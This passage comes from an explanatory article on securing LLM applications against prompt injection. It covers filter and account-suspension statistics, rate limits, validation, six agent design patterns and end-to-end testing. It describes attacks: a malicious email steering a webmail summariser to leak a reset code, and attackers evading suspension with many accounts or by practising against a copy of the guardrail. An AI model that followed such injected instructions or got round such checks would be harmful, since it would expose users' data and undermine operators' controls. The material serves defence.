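or about 24%, compared with 99% for fifty unrestricted tries. A threshold of five flags would raise it to 37%.

Allowing for the share *q* of those missed texts that the model obeys, the chance of a working attack before the third flag is

1 − (0.9118 / (0.9118 + 0.0882 × q))^3

The formula leaves out texts that pass the filter but fail on the model, since these don't bring the attacker closer to suspension. If *q* is GPT-4o's old rate of 57%, the result is about 15%, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4% it is about 1%. With fifty unrestricted tries, the figures were 92% for GPT-4o and 16% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

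Reversec also recommends rate limits, which cap the number of requests a user can send in a given period whether or not the filter flags them. At ten requests an hour, a thousand tries would take more than four days.

### Where suspension falls short

Capitella himself raised the problem of innocent users, telling Practical AI that a burst of alerts may mean the checks are faulty and that an operator who doesn't investigate will drive customers away. In Reversec's small sample of benign documents, Azure's false positive rate was 13.33%. At that rate, an honest user would reach a third flag after 22 or 23 documents on average, and would have about an even chance of suspension within the first 20. At the 3.33% rate for Amazon's guardrail, the average would be 90 documents and the chance of suspension within the first 20 would be about 3%.

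Those figures assume that flags never expire. Counting only the flags from the last minute would spare most honest users, but a patient attacker could then space out their attempts.

The other difficulties are inferred rather than drawn from published tests of suspension. An attacker could open several accounts. With ten accounts and three flags on each, the chance of at least one miss rises back to about 94%. The chance is the same for someone who returns after each of nine temporary suspensions, which is a reason to make each suspension longer than the last. How much this matters depends on the service, since a new webmail account may be free while a bank checks its customers' identity.

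Attackers can also practise on another copy of the guardrail or, as Hackett and colleagues found, on a model of their own. Their first attempt on the real application would then use wording they had already perfected, and they would have no earlier flags against them.

Suspending accounts works least well against an attacker who doesn't have one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) points out that the user of an email assistant has nothing to gain from attacking it, but an outsider who emails the user does. If the application counts flags per user, three flagged emails from an outsider could get the recipient suspended. The operator could count flags against the sender instead, but senders can change addresses. The proposal fits chatbots better, because the person typing is often the attacker. Capitella wrote in August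 2025 that rate limits and lockouts apply particularly to conversational applications.

### Controls around the model

WithSecure's LLM Applications Security Canvas has four rules. The first is to treat the model as untrusted, the next two are to validate its outputs and its inputs, and the last is suspension.

Validation doesn't have to involve another model. WithSecure recommends accepting only the kinds of content an application expects and checking the value in each field, so a recruitment tool that asks for years of experience could reject anything but a number. Capitella complained to Practical AI that people assume every check on a language model requires more machine learning. An email service can already check the domain a message came from before the model reads it. He also recalled writing software for a call centre whose staff followed a decision tree of permitted steps, and suggested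 holding a model to the same kind of tree.

For models that can operate tools, the canvas adds access control and safe interfaces. The model should have only the permissions its task requires, and the systems that receive its requests should check them again. Its tools should allow only a narrow set of operations and be free of ordinary security flaws. A shopping assistant, for example, could have a function that looks up the current customer's orders instead of open access to the order database.

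Capitella recommends that a person approve every sensitive action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend confirmation, but warn that tired or overloaded users approve unsafe actions. Even an attentive user could miss confidential data hidden in an email as invisible characters, and a draft is harder to review through a voice interface than on a screen.

To prevent leaks like the one in the webmail attack, WithSecure advises blocking links, scripts and images in the model's output unless they are on an approved list. It also recommends a content security policy, which restricts where a page can load material from. If the webmail application can't load outside images or show outside links, the attack can't leak data that way, even if the filter misses the email and the model follows the instructions in it.

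The model could still write a false summary. It could leave out an urgent message or tell the user to send money, which Capitella gave as an example of output that is hard to check. A user who believed the summary might hand over the reset code.

### Six patterns for safer agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as reading a calendar and sending an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can be made reliably secure, so they ask what a more restricted agent could do safely. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action, and they describe six ways to build agents that follow this principle.

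| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. | Trigger the wrong action from the set |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted data. | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, for a later step to combine. | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
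| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but has no tools. | Tamper with what the second model writes |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program for the task before the program handles untrusted data. | Alter the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its final answer. | Influence which information the application looks up |

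Capitella explained the patterns in an August 2025 article and published a small working application for each. He favoured them because, in his own testing, filters, protective prompts and safety training all reduced the number of successful attacks but could usually be bypassed. A limit written in ordinary code applies whatever the model does, and a developer can check it by reading the code. Brauchler (2025) similarly classes guardrails as extra layers of defence, not primary controls, in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

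Reversec Labs warns in the notes to *Secure LLM Agent Design Patterns* that the programs are simplified and unfit for live use, so they show how the patterns work but don't test how robust the patterns are.

The second version of the code-then-execute program records where each piece of text came from and does not let a model read text joined together from several untrusted sources. The webmail application joins text this way when it puts every email into one block. If each email counted as a separate source, the program would stop before the attacker's message and the reset code reached the same model. Summarising each email separately, as in map-reduce, would also keep the message and the code apart, provided that no later model read the summaries together.

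### The action selector step by step

The action selector is the strictest pattern. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate it with a customer service chatbot.

1. The developer writes a short list of actions in ordinary code, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order or directing the customer to the password settings.
2. The customer types a request in everyday language.
3. The model receives the request and the list, and picks an action. In Capitella's version it can't write any text for the customer to read.
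4. Ordinary code carries out the action and shows the customer the result, which never goes back to the model.

Suppose the customer's request contains an injected instruction to reveal another person's address. The list has no such action, so the model can't perform it even if the injection influences it. The worst it can do is choose the wrong item, such as the password page instead of the order link. An instruction hidden in the order record has no effect, because the model never reads the record.

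A list of actions with no details to fill in is of limited use, since a customer may want to ask about a particular order. Reversec Labs' second version lets the model supply an order number, but only for one of the current customer's orders. If an attacker gets the model to request someone else's order, the program rejects the number. The protection would fail if the developer put a dangerous action on the list or didn't check whose order it was.

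An action selector couldn't replace the webmail summary. It could open the inbox or search for a sender's name, but a model has to read emails to summarise them.

### What the patterns cost

How much usefulness an agent loses depends on its task. A file assistant limited to a few fixed commands loses most of its ability to handle vague requests, which was the reason for using a language model. A database agent that can't see the results of its queries can't judge whether they answer the question. An email assistant loses little, because its sequence of steps should rarely depend on the content of incoming emails.

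Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* (2026) reports that pilot projects have failed because companies restricted their agents too heavily. The security company gives no figures, but its claim is plausible because customers want agents that can read private data, take in outside information and act on both.

The patterns also leave some attacks possible. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents Against Prompt Injection*, Hirschberg (2026), a co-founder of the security software company ARMO, counts a remaining weakness in eight of the ten applications that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analysed. The count is defensible, but it combines serious weaknesses with trivial ones. In the product-review example, a malicious review can still improve the rating of the product it describes, but an attacker could do that just as easily with a glowing review. In the email example, a malicious message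 could make the assistant look up confidential information and hide it in the reply the user requested. Plan-then-execute wouldn't prevent this, because sending a reply was already part of the plan.

Strict limits on format close some of these gaps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a medical chatbot that passes a patient's symptoms to a doctor. They conclude that if the model can record symptoms only as fixed entries in a form, an injection can't pass through the form, and the chatbot keeps most of its usefulness.

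The safest programming assistant in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* offers less certain protection. One model converts outside documentation into a formal description of the available functions, with names of up to 30 characters, and the main model receives only that description. Simon Willison, who proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023, strongly supports the paper, but in a blog post of the same name he suspects that an inventive attacker could fit a harmful instruction into 30 characters (Willison, 2025). Neither the paper nor the post tests the limit.

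Because each pattern covers different attacks, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to combine them.

### Testing the whole application

In the abstract for the May 2026 talk, Capitella writes that applications have grown from single prompts into long chains of models and tools. A guardrail on one prompt can't protect such a chain. He advises developers to place controls according to how data moves through the application, what each part is allowed to do, and which risks matter for its purpose.

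Capitella recommends following inputs and outputs through every stage of an application, including results that one stage reuses from another, and checking how the guardrails at different stages affect one another. Suppose the webmail service saved its summaries, and a second model later used them to draft replies. A filter on incoming email would not check the summaries, and the second model might treat them as trusted because they came from inside the application. An injection that the filter missed could then cause harm at this later stage, and testing either model alone could miss the problem.

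*Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*, a 2025 Help Net Security interview, similarly recommends testing guardrails with the actual model and application interface in place.

The original webmail test was a small example of this approach, because Spikee sent each malicious email through the application's own summary function alongside two genuine ones. A developer who added a block on outside images to that function could resend the same 60 emails and see whether any of the 19 that had succeeded still worked.
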